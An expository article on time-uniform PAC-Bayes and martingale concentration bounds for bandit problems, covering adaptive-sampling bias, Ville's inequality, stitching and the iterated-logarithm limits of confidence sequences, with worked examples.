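# Time-Uniform PAC-Bayes Bounds in Bandit and Reinforcement Learning

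## Bandits, martingales, priors and posteriors

A time-uniform PAC-Bayes bound is an inequality from statistical learning theory that limits how far a learner's estimates can be from the true values. With high probability, it holds simultaneously for every round of a sequential problem and every probability distribution the learner might place over its hypotheses. Researchers use such bounds to analyse bandit problems and reinforcement learning, where the learner's actions determine which data it sees. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", meaning that the error is small except with a small probability that the analyst fixes beforehand.

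PAC-Bayes theory developed in the late 1990s around prediction from a fixed sample, with early papers by John Shawe-Taylor, Robert Williamson and David McAllester. *A unified recipe for deriving (time-uniform) PAC-Bayes bounds* (Chugg, Wang and Ramdas, 2023) points out that most PAC-Bayes bounds hold only at a sample size chosen before the data arrive. A bandit algorithm uses its data after every round, so it needs bounds that hold at all sample sizes simultaneously. These can be derived using martingales, a much older part of probability theory.

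### The bandit problem

A bandit problem is a repeated choice among actions in which the learner sees only the reward of the action it took. William R. Thompson posed it in 1933 with medical trials in mind. The name comes from the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit", which is why the literature calls the actions arms. In round $t$ the learner picks an arm $A_t$ and receives a reward $X_t$. Rewards from arm $a$ have mean $\mu_a$, which the learner does not know. A doctor who assigns one of two flu treatments to each arriving patient faces this problem, because the doctor never learns how the patient would have fared on the other treatment.

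A policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives the probability $\pi(a)$ of each action. In a contextual bandit the learner first observes a situation $s$, such as the patient's age, and the policy may depend on it, which gives $\pi(a \mid s)$. Without contexts, a policy earns $R(\pi)=\sum_a \pi(a)\mu_a$ per round in expectation. Regret is the expected reward lost by not playing the best policy $\pi^*$ from the start. Flynn, Reeb and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Bandit Problems*, write it as

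$$\mathrm{Reg}_T=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl(R(\pi^*)-R(\pi_t)\bigr),$$

where $\pi_t$ is the policy in round $t$. Suppose one arm pays 0.7 on average and the other 0.4. A learner that tosses a fair coin every round earns 0.55 per round, loses 0.15 against the better arm, and has a regret of 15 after 100 rounds. To do better it must find out which arm is better, and it can only do so by sometimes pulling the worse one.

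### History, martingales and stopping times

The history up to round $t$ consists of everything observed, $(A_1,X_1,\dots,A_t,X_t)$, and any random draws the learner has made. We write $\mathcal F_t$ for the collection of all events whose occurrence can be determined from this history. These collections grow with time, $\mathcal F_{t-1}\subseteq\mathcal F_t$, and their sequence is called a filtration. For example, the event "Arm 1 has given a positive reward at least twice in the first five rounds" belongs to $\mathcal F_5$ but in general not to $\mathcal F_4$.

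A quantity $Y_t$ is predictable if $\mathcal F_{t-1}$ already determines it. The probability $\pi_t(a)$ that the learner pulls arm $a$ in round $t$ is predictable, since the learner computes it from past rounds, but the reward $X_t$ is not.

A martingale is a process $M_t$ with finite expected size whose expected next value, given the history, equals its present value:

$$\mathbb E[M_t\mid\mathcal F_{t-1}]=M_{t-1}.$$

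The standard example of a martingale is the running total of a gambler who wins one euro on heads and loses one on tails with a fair coin. If the gambler is three euros ahead, the expected total after the next toss is still three euros. For a supermartingale, the equality weakens to $\mathbb E[M_t\mid\mathcal F_{t-1}]\le M_{t-1}$. An example is the running total of a gambler who bets one euro on red at every spin of a roulette wheel with 37 pockets. Each bet wins with probability 18/37 and loses with probability 19/37, so the total falls by 1/37 of a euro per spin on average.

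The supermartingales that matter for concentration bounds are exponentials. Let $M_t$ be the coin gambler's total, fix a number $\lambda$ (the scale parameter), and set

$$L_t=\exp\!\left(\lambda M_t-\tfrac{\lambda^2}{2}t\right).$$

Each toss multiplies $L_t$ by a factor with mean $\tfrac12(e^{\lambda}+e^{-\lambda})\,e^{-\lambda^2/2}$. This mean is never more than 1 (for $\lambda=1$ it is about 0.94), so $L_t$ is a supermartingale. It is also nonnegative and starts at 1. Because $L_t$ has these three properties, Ville's inequality (next section) bounds the probability that it ever becomes large.

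Chugg and colleagues mistakenly give the running average of independent rewards, minus its true mean, as an example of a martingale. If a fair 0-or-1 arm gives a reward of 1 on the first pull, the average is 1, but the expected average after a second pull is 3/4. The sum of the centred rewards is a martingale. The average instead drifts back towards the true mean as new data arrive, which causes problems below.

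A stopping time $\tau$ is a round at which one stops, chosen by a rule that uses only the history so far, meaning that the event $\{\tau\le t\}$ belongs to $\mathcal F_t$ for every $t$. The first round at which a gambler's winnings reach 100 is a stopping time, even though that round may never come. The round just before the first loss is not a stopping time, because the gambler would need to know the next toss. *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (2022) informally describes a stopping time as a sample size chosen in light of the data.

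### What adaptive data collection breaks

Suppose two arms each give a reward of 1 or 0 with probability 1/2. The learner pulls each arm once, then pulls the one with the higher reward again, breaking a tie with a fair coin. The expected sample mean of arm 1, its total reward divided by its number of pulls, is not 1/2, even though every reward has mean 1/2.

The first two pulls have four equally likely outcomes.

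- Arm 1 pays 1 and arm 2 pays 0. The learner pulls arm 1 again, and its sample mean ends at 1 or at 1/2 with equal chance, 3/4 on average.
- Arm 1 pays 0 and arm 2 pays 1. Arm 2 gets the third pull, and arm 1 stays at 0.
- Both pay 1. With probability 1/2 arm 1 gets another pull and averages 3/4; otherwise it stays at 1. The expectation is 7/8.
- Both pay 0. With probability 1/2 arm 1 gets another pull and averages 1/4; otherwise it stays at 0. The expectation is 1/8.

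The average over the four cases is $\tfrac14\left(\tfrac34+0+\tfrac78+\tfrac18\right)=\tfrac7{16}$. By symmetry the same holds for arm 2, so the learner's data understate both arms.

We now take the total reward, without dividing it by the number of pulls, and subtract 1/2 for each pull. All entries below are expectations for arm 1.

| First rewards (arm 1, arm 2) | Sample mean | Total reward | Pulls | Total minus 1/2 per pull |
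|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 3/4 | 3/2 | 2 | 1/2 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1/2 |
| 1, 1 | 7/8 | 5/4 | 3/2 | 1/2 |
| 0, 0 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 3/2 | −1/2 |
| Average | 7/16 | 3/4 | 3/2 | 0 |

The last column averages to zero. In each row it equals the first reward minus 1/2, because any further pull adds 1/2 to the expected total and the subtraction removes that 1/2. This holds however the learner decided on that pull, as long as it decided before seeing the result.

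The division does the damage. Bowden and Trippa (2015), in *Unbiased estimation for response adaptive clinical trials*, explain the mechanism with patients. If a treatment does well early by luck, the trial assigns more patients to it, and the estimate has room to fall back towards the truth. If it does badly early by bad luck, few further patients receive it and the low estimate sticks. They also derive an exact formula for trials of fixed size. With $\hat\mu_a$ for the sample mean of arm $a$ and $N_a$ for its number of pulls,

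$$\mathbb E[\hat\mu_a]-\mu_a=-\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\hat\mu_a,N_a)}{\mathbb E[N_a]}.$$

In the two-arm example the covariance is 3/32 and the expected number of pulls 3/2, which gives −1/16, the distance from 1/2 to 7/16.

In *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017) work through nearly the same example, except that ties always go to arm 1. They find a bias of $-\tfrac12\mu_1(1-\mu_1)\mu_2$ for that arm, which is again −1/16 when both means are 1/2. Their general theorem needs two conditions on the selection rule. Raising an arm's sample mean must never stop the rule from pulling that arm, and when the rule passes over an arm, that arm's rewards must not affect which other arm it picks. Under these conditions, each arm's expected sample mean is at most its true mean, with equality only if the number of pulls does not depend on that arm's observed rewards.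 Greedy selection and several standard bandit algorithms meet both conditions.

The theorem covers a fixed arm at a fixed time. *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2019) shows that stopping rules can instead bias the sample mean upward. Suppose an arm gives reward 0 or 1 with equal probability, and we pull it until the first 1, which takes $N$ pulls. Its total is 1 and its sample mean is $1/N$, whose expectation is $\ln 2\approx0.69$, above the true mean of 1/2. The centred total is $1-N/2$, whose expectation is again zero because the expected number of pulls is 2. Shin and colleagues prove more generally that, at any stopping time with a finite expected number of pulls, an arm's expected total reward equals its true mean times its expected number of pulls. They also extend the covariance formula to such stopping times.

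Bowden and Trippa found the bias generally small in the designs they studied, but *A Bayesian adaptive design for clinical trials in rare diseases* found biases of up to 0.2 in the estimated treatment effect when simulating two bandit designs with 75 observations, and none under fixed randomisation. In *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference*, Wang, Chen and Lu (2026) analyse UCB1, which always pulls the arm with the largest sum of sample mean and exploration bonus $\sqrt{2\log t/n}$, where $n$ is the arm's number of pulls so far. For any arm that is not the unique best one, the bias measured in standard errors shrinks only like $1/\sqrt{\log T}$. With two equally good fair arms, the leading term of their formula is about −0.067 standard errors after a thousand rounds and −0.048 after a million. More exploration reduces the bias but raises the regret. Within the family of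 UCB rules they study, the standardised bias times the square root of the regret tends to a constant, provided at least one arm is worse than the best.

A few hundredths of a standard error would hardly justify a new theory. The larger difficulty is that textbook confidence intervals take the sample size as given, whereas here the rewards themselves decide how large the sample becomes. Martingales remove this difficulty. For arm $a$, define

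$$M_t(a)=\sum_{s=1}^{t}\mathbf 1\{A_s=a\}\,(X_s-\mu_a),$$

where the indicator $\mathbf 1\{A_s=a\}$ equals 1 if the learner pulled arm $a$ in round $s$ and 0 otherwise. Given the history and the choice of arm, the next reward has mean $\mu_a$, so the next term has mean zero under any selection rule whatever. Hence $M_t(a)$ is a martingale. The sample mean can then come back in through the identity $\hat\mu_a-\mu_a=M_t(a)/N_a(t)$: an analyst who bounds the numerator for every value that the denominator might take also has a bound on the error of the sample mean, bias included. The same approach serves other estimates, such as those that use importance weighting to judge a policy the learner did not play.

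### Priors and posteriors

So far the unknown has been the mean of one arm. A learner usually weighs many hypotheses at once. A hypothesis $\theta$ may be a policy, or a complete guess at all the mean rewards. In PAC-Bayes theory the prior $\nu$ is a reference distribution over hypotheses, which the analyst ordinarily fixes before seeing data. The posterior $\rho$ is any distribution over hypotheses that the learner adopts afterwards. The KL divergence measures how far the posterior has moved:

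$$\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\nu)=\mathbb E_{\theta\sim\rho}\!\left[\log\frac{\rho(\theta)}{\nu(\theta)}\right],$$

with densities in place of probabilities for continuous hypotheses. It is zero if the two distributions agree, and infinite if the posterior gives weight to something that the prior rules out. If the prior is uniform over $K$ hypotheses and the posterior puts all its weight on one of them, it equals $\log K$.

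The terms "prior" and "posterior" come from Bayesian statistics and are misleading in PAC-Bayes. A Bayesian posterior follows from Bayes' rule, which multiplies the prior weight of each hypothesis by the probability that hypothesis gave to the observed data, then rescales the weights to sum to 1. A PAC-Bayes posterior need not follow this rule. Rivasplata, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2020), in *PAC-Bayes Analysis Beyond the Usual Bounds*, describe the prior as an analytical device that the learning algorithm may or may not use, and place no restriction on the posterior.

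Suppose an arm pays 1 with probability either 1/4 or 3/4, the prior gives each possibility weight 1/2, and one pull pays 1. Bayes' rule puts weight 3/4 on the higher value, at a KL divergence of about 0.13 from the prior. A learner could instead put all its weight on the higher value, which raises the KL divergence to $\log 2\approx0.69$. Putting all the weight on the lower value would be a poor choice given the data, but a PAC-Bayes bound would still hold. A less extreme choice is the Gibbs posterior, $\rho(\theta)\propto e^{-\gamma\hat L(\theta)}\nu(\theta)$, where $\nu$ is the prior, $\hat L(\theta)$ is the average loss of hypothesis $\theta$ on the data, and the analyst picks $\gamma>0$ to set how quickly weight shrinks as loss grows. Bayes' rule is the special case in which the loss is the negative log-likelihood and $\gamma$ is the number of observations.

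A bound of Olivier Catoni's from 2003, which Chugg and colleagues use as their introductory example, shows what the KL divergence is for. Let losses lie between 0 and 1, let the $n$ observations be independent draws from one distribution, and let $L(\theta)$ be the expected loss of hypothesis $\theta$. Fix the prior $\nu$, the scale parameter $\lambda>0$ and the error probability $\delta$ in advance. Then with probability at least $1-\delta$, for all posteriors $\rho$ at once,

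$$\mathbb E_{\theta\sim\rho}\bigl[L(\theta)-\hat L(\theta)\bigr]\le\frac{\lambda}{8n}+\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\nu)+\log(1/\delta)}{\lambda}.$$

With $n=1000$, $\delta=0.05$ and $\lambda=172$, the right-hand side is about 0.043 for a posterior concentrated on one of two equally weighted hypotheses, and about 0.040 for one that splits its weight three to one. The bound is valid whether or not the prior is true or anyone believes it, though a badly chosen prior makes the KL divergence large and the bound loose. Bayesian credible statements, by contrast, take their probabilities from the prior and the assumed model.

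### Two kinds of dependence

Catoni's bound lets the posterior depend on the data, but it assumes independent observations and a sample size fixed in advance. In a bandit problem, observations are dependent because the learner uses $X_1,\dots,X_{t-1}$ to choose the arm $A_t$ that produces $X_t$. Martingale methods handle this dependence for any single hypothesis fixed in advance, because a centred reward has mean zero given the past.

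Martingale arguments alone do not account for a hypothesis chosen after seeing the data. Suppose two arms each give a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability, and we pull each once and select the one with the higher reward. The selected arm's expected reward on that pull is 3/4, although each arm's centred reward has mean zero. With $K$ arms and standard normal noise, the selected reward exceeds its arm's mean by roughly $\sqrt{2\log K}$, a classical fact that Shin and colleagues cite as an example of selection bias. Here $\log K$ is the KL divergence between a posterior concentrated on the selected arm and a uniform prior over the arms. The change-of-measure formula generalises this, using the KL divergence to correct for choosing after seeing the data.

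The prior may also depend on data. Chugg and colleagues' proof swaps the order of averaging over the prior and over the data, which is valid because their prior does not depend on the data. After a thousand rounds, however, one might want to centre the prior using the data from those rounds, so that later posteriors lie close to it and the KL divergence stays small. In a bandit problem, the posterior after round $t$ is also often used to select the action in round $t+1$, so the distribution that the bound must cover helps generate the next observation.

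## Why a bound must hold at every round

Suppose a learner pulls one arm repeatedly and, after each pull, puts an interval of half-width $w_n$ around the sample mean $\hat\mu_n$. A pointwise guarantee for these intervals reads

$$\text{for each } n:\quad \mathbb P\bigl(|\hat\mu_n-\mu|\le w_n\bigr)\ge 1-\delta.$$

A time-uniform guarantee moves the words "for all $n$" inside the probability:

$$\mathbb P\bigl(\text{for all } n:\ |\hat\mu_n-\mu|\le w_n\bigr)\ge 1-\delta.$$

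If $\delta=0.05$ and 1,000 learners each pull their own copy of the arm, the pointwise guarantee allows about 50 of them to have a wrong interval after any given number of pulls. Those 50 can be different learners each time, so every learner may be wrong at some point. The time-uniform guarantee allows only about 50 learners to ever have a wrong interval.

### Repeated checking

Medical statisticians met this difference early, because researchers like to test their data as they come in. In 1969 Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated how often a researcher who repeats a 5% significance test after every observation finds an effect that does not exist. Ludbrook (2003), in *Interim analyses of data as they accumulate in laboratory experimentation*, reprints some of their figures:

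| Tests so far | False positives, normal data | False positives, win-or-lose data |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19.4% | 5.5% |
| 20 | 24.8% | 10.7% |
| 50 | 32.0% | 17.1% |
| 100 | 37.4% | 22.7% |

Win-or-lose data give lower rates because no result from a handful of such outcomes is very improbable. Even five wins out of five have a two-sided probability of 1/16, which is above 5%. According to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, McPherson later showed that a threshold of 1.07% at each of ten tests brings the overall rate back to 5%. He also insisted that a trial's protocol state the number and timing of the tests in advance.

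With more tests, the false-positive rate goes on rising towards 100%. To see why, suppose the researcher looks only after 100 observations, then 10,000, then a million, and so on. At each look 99% of the data are new, so the results are nearly independent, and each has about a 5% chance of being significant. Sooner or later one of them will be. The law of the iterated logarithm gives the exact size of the fluctuations. If $S_n$ is the sum of $n$ independent centred rewards with standard deviation $\sigma$, then with probability 1

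$$\limsup_{n\to\infty}\frac{S_n}{\sigma\sqrt{2n\log\log n}}=1.$$

The error of the sample mean, measured in standard errors, repeatedly returns to about $\sqrt{2\log\log n}$, which grows without limit. A 95% interval that always extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the sample mean must therefore eventually exclude the true mean. The same is true of an interval that extends three or ten standard errors, though it happens much later.

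### Where a bandit analysis needs all rounds

The number of times a learner pulls an arm is random and depends on the rewards. Suppose an arm pays 1/2 on average, and a learner pulls it until the 95% confidence interval excludes 1/2, to find out whether the arm is better or worse than that. After any fixed number of pulls, the interval contains the true mean with probability 95%. But by the law of the iterated logarithm, the learner will eventually stop with probability 1, and the interval will then be wrong. Bandit algorithms use milder versions of this rule. For example, an algorithm that drops an arm once its interval lies below another arm's will stop pulling it just when its sample mean is unusually low.

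A regret proof also uses the intervals in every round. Consider a learner that always pulls the arm with the highest upper confidence limit $U_a(t)=\hat\mu_a(t)+w_a(t)$, and let $a^*$ be the best arm. If all intervals are correct in round $t$, then

$$\mu_{a^*}\le U_{a^*}(t)\le U_{A_t}(t)\le \mu_{A_t}+2w_{A_t}(t),$$

so the round costs at most twice the half-width for the arm pulled. The proof then adds up these half-widths over all rounds. With rewards between 0 and 1, a round in which an interval fails can cost up to 1. If each round has its own 5% chance of failure, the proof must allow for an expected loss of $0.05\,T$ after $T$ rounds, which is proportional to $T$, like the regret of a learner that never learns.

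An analyst who knows the horizon $T$ can avoid this by lowering the failure probability per round to $1/T$, so that the expected loss from failures is at most 1. But many learners have no fixed horizon. A recommendation system runs until someone replaces it, and sponsors may extend a trial. McPherson's 1.07% threshold also depends on knowing the number of tests in advance, since it is correct for ten but too lenient for eleven.

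### Ville's inequality

Let $L_t$ be a nonnegative supermartingale with $\mathbb E[L_0]\le1$. Ville's inequality states that

$$\mathbb P\bigl(\text{there is a } t \text{ with } L_t\ge 1/\delta\bigr)\le\delta.$$

A gambler who starts with one euro, plays only fair or unfavourable games and cannot go into debt has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever holding 20 euros.

The proof stops the process when it first becomes large. Let $\tau$ be the first round with $L_t\ge1/\delta$, or infinity if there is none, and let $L_{t\wedge\tau}$ be the process that follows $L_t$ up to round $\tau$ and stays constant afterwards. Its change in round $t$ is

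$$L_{t\wedge\tau}-L_{(t-1)\wedge\tau}=\mathbf 1\{\tau\ge t\}\,(L_t-L_{t-1}).$$

The history up to round $t-1$ already determines whether $\tau\ge t$, so the indicator is predictable. The expected change given the history is therefore the indicator times a number that is at most zero. Hence the stopped process is also a supermartingale, and $\mathbb E[L_{n\wedge\tau}]\le\mathbb E[L_0]\le1$ for every $n$. If $\tau\le n$, the stopped process stands at $1/\delta$ or more in round $n$; otherwise it is at least zero. This gives

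$$\tfrac1\delta\,\mathbb P(\tau\le n)\le\mathbb E[L_{n\wedge\tau}]\le1.$$

So $\mathbb P(\tau\le n)\le\delta$ for every $n$, and letting $n$ grow to infinity completes the proof.

Markov's inequality gives the bound $\delta$ on the probability that $L_n\ge1/\delta$ in one particular round. Ville's inequality gives the same bound on the probability that this happens in at least one round, and the bound cannot be improved in general. For example, a gambler who starts with one euro and stakes everything on each toss of a fair coin reaches 32 euros exactly when he wins the first five tosses, which has probability 1/32, equal to Ville's bound.

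The process must be nonnegative. The coin gambler's running total is a martingale, but it can fall below any level, and it reaches 100 with probability 1. *A Generalisation of Ville's Inequality to Monotonic Lower Bounds and Thresholds* (2025) allows the process to go negative as long as it stays above a known lower bound, which may decrease over time.

Jean Ville published the inequality in 1939. Textbooks often credit it to Joseph Doob, although Doob acknowledged Ville's priority, as Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018) note in *Time-uniform Chernoff bounds via nonnegative supermartingales*.

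### Exponential supermartingales

To apply Ville's inequality to rewards, we need a nonnegative supermartingale that becomes large whenever the estimate is far off. The exponential from the coin example in the previous section works for a wide class of rewards. Let $\xi_t$ be a centred reward, with $\mathbb E[\xi_t\mid\mathcal F_{t-1}]=0$. It is conditionally sub-Gaussian with parameter $\sigma$ if

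$$\mathbb E\bigl[e^{\lambda\xi_t}\mid\mathcal F_{t-1}\bigr]\le e^{\lambda^2\sigma^2/2}\quad\text{for every real }\lambda.$$

Normal noise with variance $\sigma^2$ satisfies this with equality. Write $S_t=\xi_1+\dots+\xi_t$, fix the scale parameter $\lambda$, and define

$$L_t=\exp\Bigl(\lambda S_t-\tfrac{\lambda^2\sigma^2}{2}t\Bigr).$$

The one-step check takes one line:

$$\mathbb E[L_t\mid\mathcal F_{t-1}]=L_{t-1}\,e^{-\lambda^2\sigma^2/2}\,\mathbb E\bigl[e^{\lambda\xi_t}\mid\mathcal F_{t-1}\bigr]\le L_{t-1}.$$

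The calculation does not use independence, so the distribution of $\xi_t$ may depend on the past in any way, provided its mean is zero and the sub-Gaussian condition holds.

Bounded rewards meet the condition automatically. Suppose $\xi_t$ lies between $c$ and $d$ and has mean zero given the history. The exponential function is convex, so on this interval it lies below the straight line that joins its endpoints:

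$$e^{\lambda\xi_t}\le\frac{d-\xi_t}{d-c}\,e^{\lambda c}+\frac{\xi_t-c}{d-c}\,e^{\lambda d}.$$

Taking conditional expectations removes $\xi_t$ from the right-hand side and leaves $(d\,e^{\lambda c}-c\,e^{\lambda d})/(d-c)$. Let $\varphi(\lambda)$ be the logarithm of this quantity. Then $\varphi(0)=\varphi'(0)=0$, and $\varphi''(\lambda)$ is the variance of a random variable that takes only the values $c$ and $d$, so it is at most $(d-c)^2/4$. Taylor's theorem gives $\varphi(\lambda)\le\lambda^2(d-c)^2/8$, so $\xi_t$ is sub-Gaussian with $\sigma=(d-c)/2$. This is Hoeffding's lemma, and for rewards between 0 and 1 it gives $\sigma=1/2$.

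In a bandit problem the exponent must count pulls instead of rounds. For arm $a$, with the martingale $M_t(a)$ and pull count $N_a(t)$ of the previous section, set

$$L_t=\exp\Bigl(\lambda M_t(a)-\tfrac{\lambda^2\sigma^2}{2}N_a(t)\Bigr).$$

When the learner pulls an arm other than $a$, neither term changes, so $L_t$ stays the same. When it pulls arm $a$, the one-step check applies. Hence $L_t$ is a supermartingale under any selection rule, even though the number of pulls is random.

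Ville's inequality now says that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, $L_t$ stays below $1/\delta$ in all rounds. We take logarithms and divide by $\lambda N_a(t)$, for $\lambda>0$. Then, in every round after the first pull of arm $a$,

$$\hat\mu_a(t)-\mu_a<\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{\lambda N_a(t)}+\frac{\lambda\sigma^2}{2}.$$

Applying the same argument to $-\lambda$ bounds the error in the other direction, and using $\delta/2$ for each direction gives an interval.

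In the Chernoff-bounds paper, Howard and colleagues generalise this construction. They replace $\lambda^2/2$ by other functions of $\lambda$, which cover rewards with heavier tails, and the pull count by any running measure of accumulated variance. The resulting theorem strengthens twenty published inequalities, most of them by extending a bound for a single time or a finite horizon to all times. Hoeffding's inequality of 1963 is one example. For increments between −1 and 1, it bounds the probability that $S_m\ge x$ at one fixed time $m$ by $e^{-x^2/2m}$. Taking $\lambda=x/m$ in the exponential supermartingale gives the same number for a larger event:

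$$\mathbb P\Bigl(\text{there is a } t\text{ with } S_t\ge\tfrac x2+\tfrac{x}{2m}t\Bigr)\le e^{-x^2/2m}.$$

The line on the right passes through the point $(m,x)$, so the bound covers both Hoeffding's event and crossings at every other time. David Blackwell proved this version in 1997. For Brownian motion, the continuous-time limit of the coin gambler's total, the inequality holds with equality.

### Ville's inequality and the union bound

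The union bound offers a more elementary route. The probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities, so an analyst can allot the failure probability $\delta/(n(n+1))$ to sample size $n$. These shares add up to $\delta$ over all $n$. With sub-Gaussian rewards the half-width becomes

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2\log\bigl(2n(n+1)/\delta\bigr)}{n}}.$$

The union bound is valid but looser than necessary, because it treats failures at different sample sizes as if they never coincided. The sample means after 1,000 and 1,001 pulls are almost identical, so their bounds usually fail together. In Ludbrook's comparison of adjustments for ten tests, the one that treats the tests as independent, which is almost identical to the union bound, gives a threshold of 0.5% per test. Accounting for the overlap between the tests raises it to 1.1%. For 20 tests, the thresholds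 are 0.3% and 0.8%.

A bound built from a single exponential supermartingale holds at all sample sizes simultaneously. At the sample size for which the analyst tuned $\lambda$, it is no wider than a bound for that size alone, but its half-width never shrinks below $\lambda\sigma^2/2$, however large the sample.

Combining the two methods gives better results. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, divide time into epochs, each twice as long as the one before, for instance. Within each epoch they use Ville's inequality with a $\lambda$ suited to it, and they apply the union bound only across epochs. By time $n$ there have been about $\log n$ epochs, so the latest one has a share of $\delta$ that is a power of $1/\log n$, and the logarithm of that share contributes a term of order $\log\log n$. For $\sigma=1$ this technique,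 called stitching, yields the half-width

$$1.7\sqrt{\frac{\log\log(2n)+0.72\log(10.4/\delta)}{n}}.$$

The table compares half-widths for $\sigma=1$ and $\delta=0.05$, calculated from the formulas above.

| Method | $n=100$ | $n=1{,}000$ | $n=10{,}000$ | $n=1{,}000{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid at one fixed $n$ only | 0.272 | 0.086 | 0.027 | 0.0027 |
| One supermartingale, tuned for $n=1{,}000$ | 0.472 | 0.086 | 0.047 | 0.0430 |
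| Union bound over every $n$ | 0.508 | 0.187 | 0.066 | 0.0079 |
| Stitching | 0.399 | 0.130 | 0.042 | 0.0043 |

Chugg and colleagues dismiss naive union bounds over all times as too loose. Here the union bound gives an interval two to three times as wide as the fixed-$n$ interval, so a learner using it would still learn but would need several times as many pulls to reach the same precision. Averaging the supermartingale over many values of $\lambda$ also keeps the interval shrinking. The same kind of averaging over hypotheses makes a bound hold for every posterior.

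### Confidence sequences and stopping times

A confidence sequence is a sequence of sets $C_1,C_2,\dots$, each computed from the data so far, such that with probability at least $1-\delta$ all of them contain the unknown quantity. Donald Darling and Herbert Robbins introduced the idea in 1967. Stitching, the union bound and the single supermartingale all produce confidence sequences, but the intervals from the single supermartingale do not shrink to a point.

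The confidence level stays valid however the learner chooses the time $\tau$ at which it stops. If $C_\tau$ misses the true mean, then some set in the sequence misses it, which happens with probability at most $\delta$. As Howard and colleagues point out, the guarantee even covers random times that are not stopping times, such as a round that an analyst picks afterwards because its interval looks most striking. Conversely, a sequence of sets that is valid at every stopping time must be a confidence sequence, because the first round in which the set misses the true mean is itself a stopping time.

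The supermartingale property guarantees $\mathbb E[L_\tau]\le1$ at stopping times, but not at other random times. For the gambler who stakes everything on each toss, the money held just before the first loss equals $2^k$ euros with probability $2^{-(k+1)}$, so its expectation is infinite. The probability that it reaches 32 euros is still 1/32, so Ville's inequality holds even at this random time.

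A learner may also intersect the intervals as it goes. If all of them contain the true mean, so does their intersection, so the narrower interval keeps the same coverage guarantee. If the intersection becomes empty, either the run is among the fraction of at most $\delta$ on which the bound fails, or one of the assumptions is false.

If each of two arms has a 95% confidence sequence for its mean, the union bound guarantees that both sequences are correct with probability at least 90%. Multiplying the probabilities would give 90.25%, but that requires independence, which a time-uniform bound does not provide when the learner's choices link the arms. The 95% guarantee also applies to all runs taken together, and it may fail among runs that stopped for a particular reason. If a learner samples an arm whose mean is 1/2 and stops when the interval excludes 1/2, it stops in at most 5% of runs,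 but the interval is wrong in every run that stops.

The guarantee also depends on the assumptions about the rewards. In *Gaussian-efficient nonasymptotic confidence sets for unbounded means* (2026), Ramdas and Martinez-Taboada allow rewards that are dependent and differ in distribution, but every reward must have the same mean given the past. If an arm's mean drifts, the martingale argument still bounds how far the estimate is from the average of the arm's means at the times it was pulled, but that average may be far from the arm's current mean.

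Understating the noise is worse. Suppose an analyst uses the stitched interval with $\sigma=1$ when the true standard deviation is 2. By the law of the iterated logarithm, the error reaches about $2.83\sqrt{\log\log n/n}$ infinitely often. This exceeds the interval's half-width from roughly ten thousand pulls onwards, so an interval meant to cover the true mean at every round with 95% probability will, with probability 1, eventually miss it. With the same mistake, a 95% interval for one fixed sample size would be half as wide as it should be, but would still cover the true mean about two thirds of the time.

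### How narrow a confidence sequence can be

The law of the iterated logarithm limits all confidence sequences centred on the sample mean. Their half-width cannot stay below $\sigma\sqrt{2\log\log n/n}$ by any fixed factor, or the fluctuations would break through it. Duchi and Haque (2024), in *An information-theoretic lower bound in time-uniform estimation*, show that using some other estimator does not change this rate. For normal rewards, every estimator with time-uniform error bound $w_n$ must satisfy

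$$w_n\ge\frac{\sigma}{2}\sqrt{\frac{(1-\delta)\log\log n}{n}}\quad\text{for infinitely many } n.$$

The proof turns estimation into an infinite sequence of tests. The unknown mean is a sum of ever smaller terms, each either present or absent, so an accurate estimate reveals one term after another. Each term is a third the size of the previous one, and detecting it takes about nine times as much data. Since the estimator must get all the terms right with probability at least $1-\delta$, the error probabilities of the tests must have a finite sum. For infinitely many $k$, the $k$-th test must therefore have an error probability of order $1/k$ or less, which multiplies the data it needs by $\log k$. The sample size $n$ is by then roughly $9^k$, so $\log k$ is about $\log\log n$.

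Duchi and Haque also give a simple method that attains this rate without martingales. The learner updates its estimate only when the number of observations is a power of two, and a union bound covers those times. Their lower bound has a constant of about 0.49 for $\delta=0.05$, while the constant in the law of the iterated logarithm is $\sqrt2\approx1.41$. The lower bound therefore determines the rate but not the best constant for arbitrary estimators.

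Ramdas and Martinez-Taboada recently attained the constant $\sqrt2$ for intervals around the sample mean. They construct an explicit confidence sequence whose half-width approaches $\sigma\sqrt{2\log\log n/n}$ when the rewards are independent and identically distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. The learner doesn't need to know $\sigma$, only an upper bound $s$ on it that satisfies the sub-Gaussian condition. In their simulations with $\sigma=s/2$, the intervals after 10,000 observations were 0.48 to 0.53 times as wide as those of a standard confidence sequence based on $s$ alone.

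Balsubramani (2026), in *The multiply iterated law of the iterated logarithm*, examines the next term. Spreading a limited error probability over infinitely many time scales costs slightly more than $\log\log n$. A boundary for $S_n$ of the form

$$\sigma\sqrt{2n\bigl(\log\log n+c\,\log\log\log n\bigr)}$$

is achievable for large $n$ if $c$ is greater than 3/2, and not if it is smaller. At a million observations $\log\log n$ is about 2.63 and the correction with $c=3/2$ about 1.45, so even there the leading term alone gives a poor idea of the width.

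In practice, learners may do better with a bound that has a worse asymptotic rate. Howard and colleagues compared several boundaries, including one obtained by averaging over $\lambda$ with normal weights. Its half-width shrinks only like $\sqrt{\log n/n}$, but when tuned for 300 observations, it was narrower than the boundaries with the iterated-logarithm rate over about three orders of magnitude in sample size. *Closed-form empirical Bernstein confidence sequences for scalars and matrices* (2025) and the bandit thesis *Mathematics of statistical sequential decision-making* (2024) likewise report that bounds with the optimal rate tend to be wider at realistic sample sizes. *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) explains that all rounds share one failure probability, so a bound that is tighter in late rounds must be looser in early ones.

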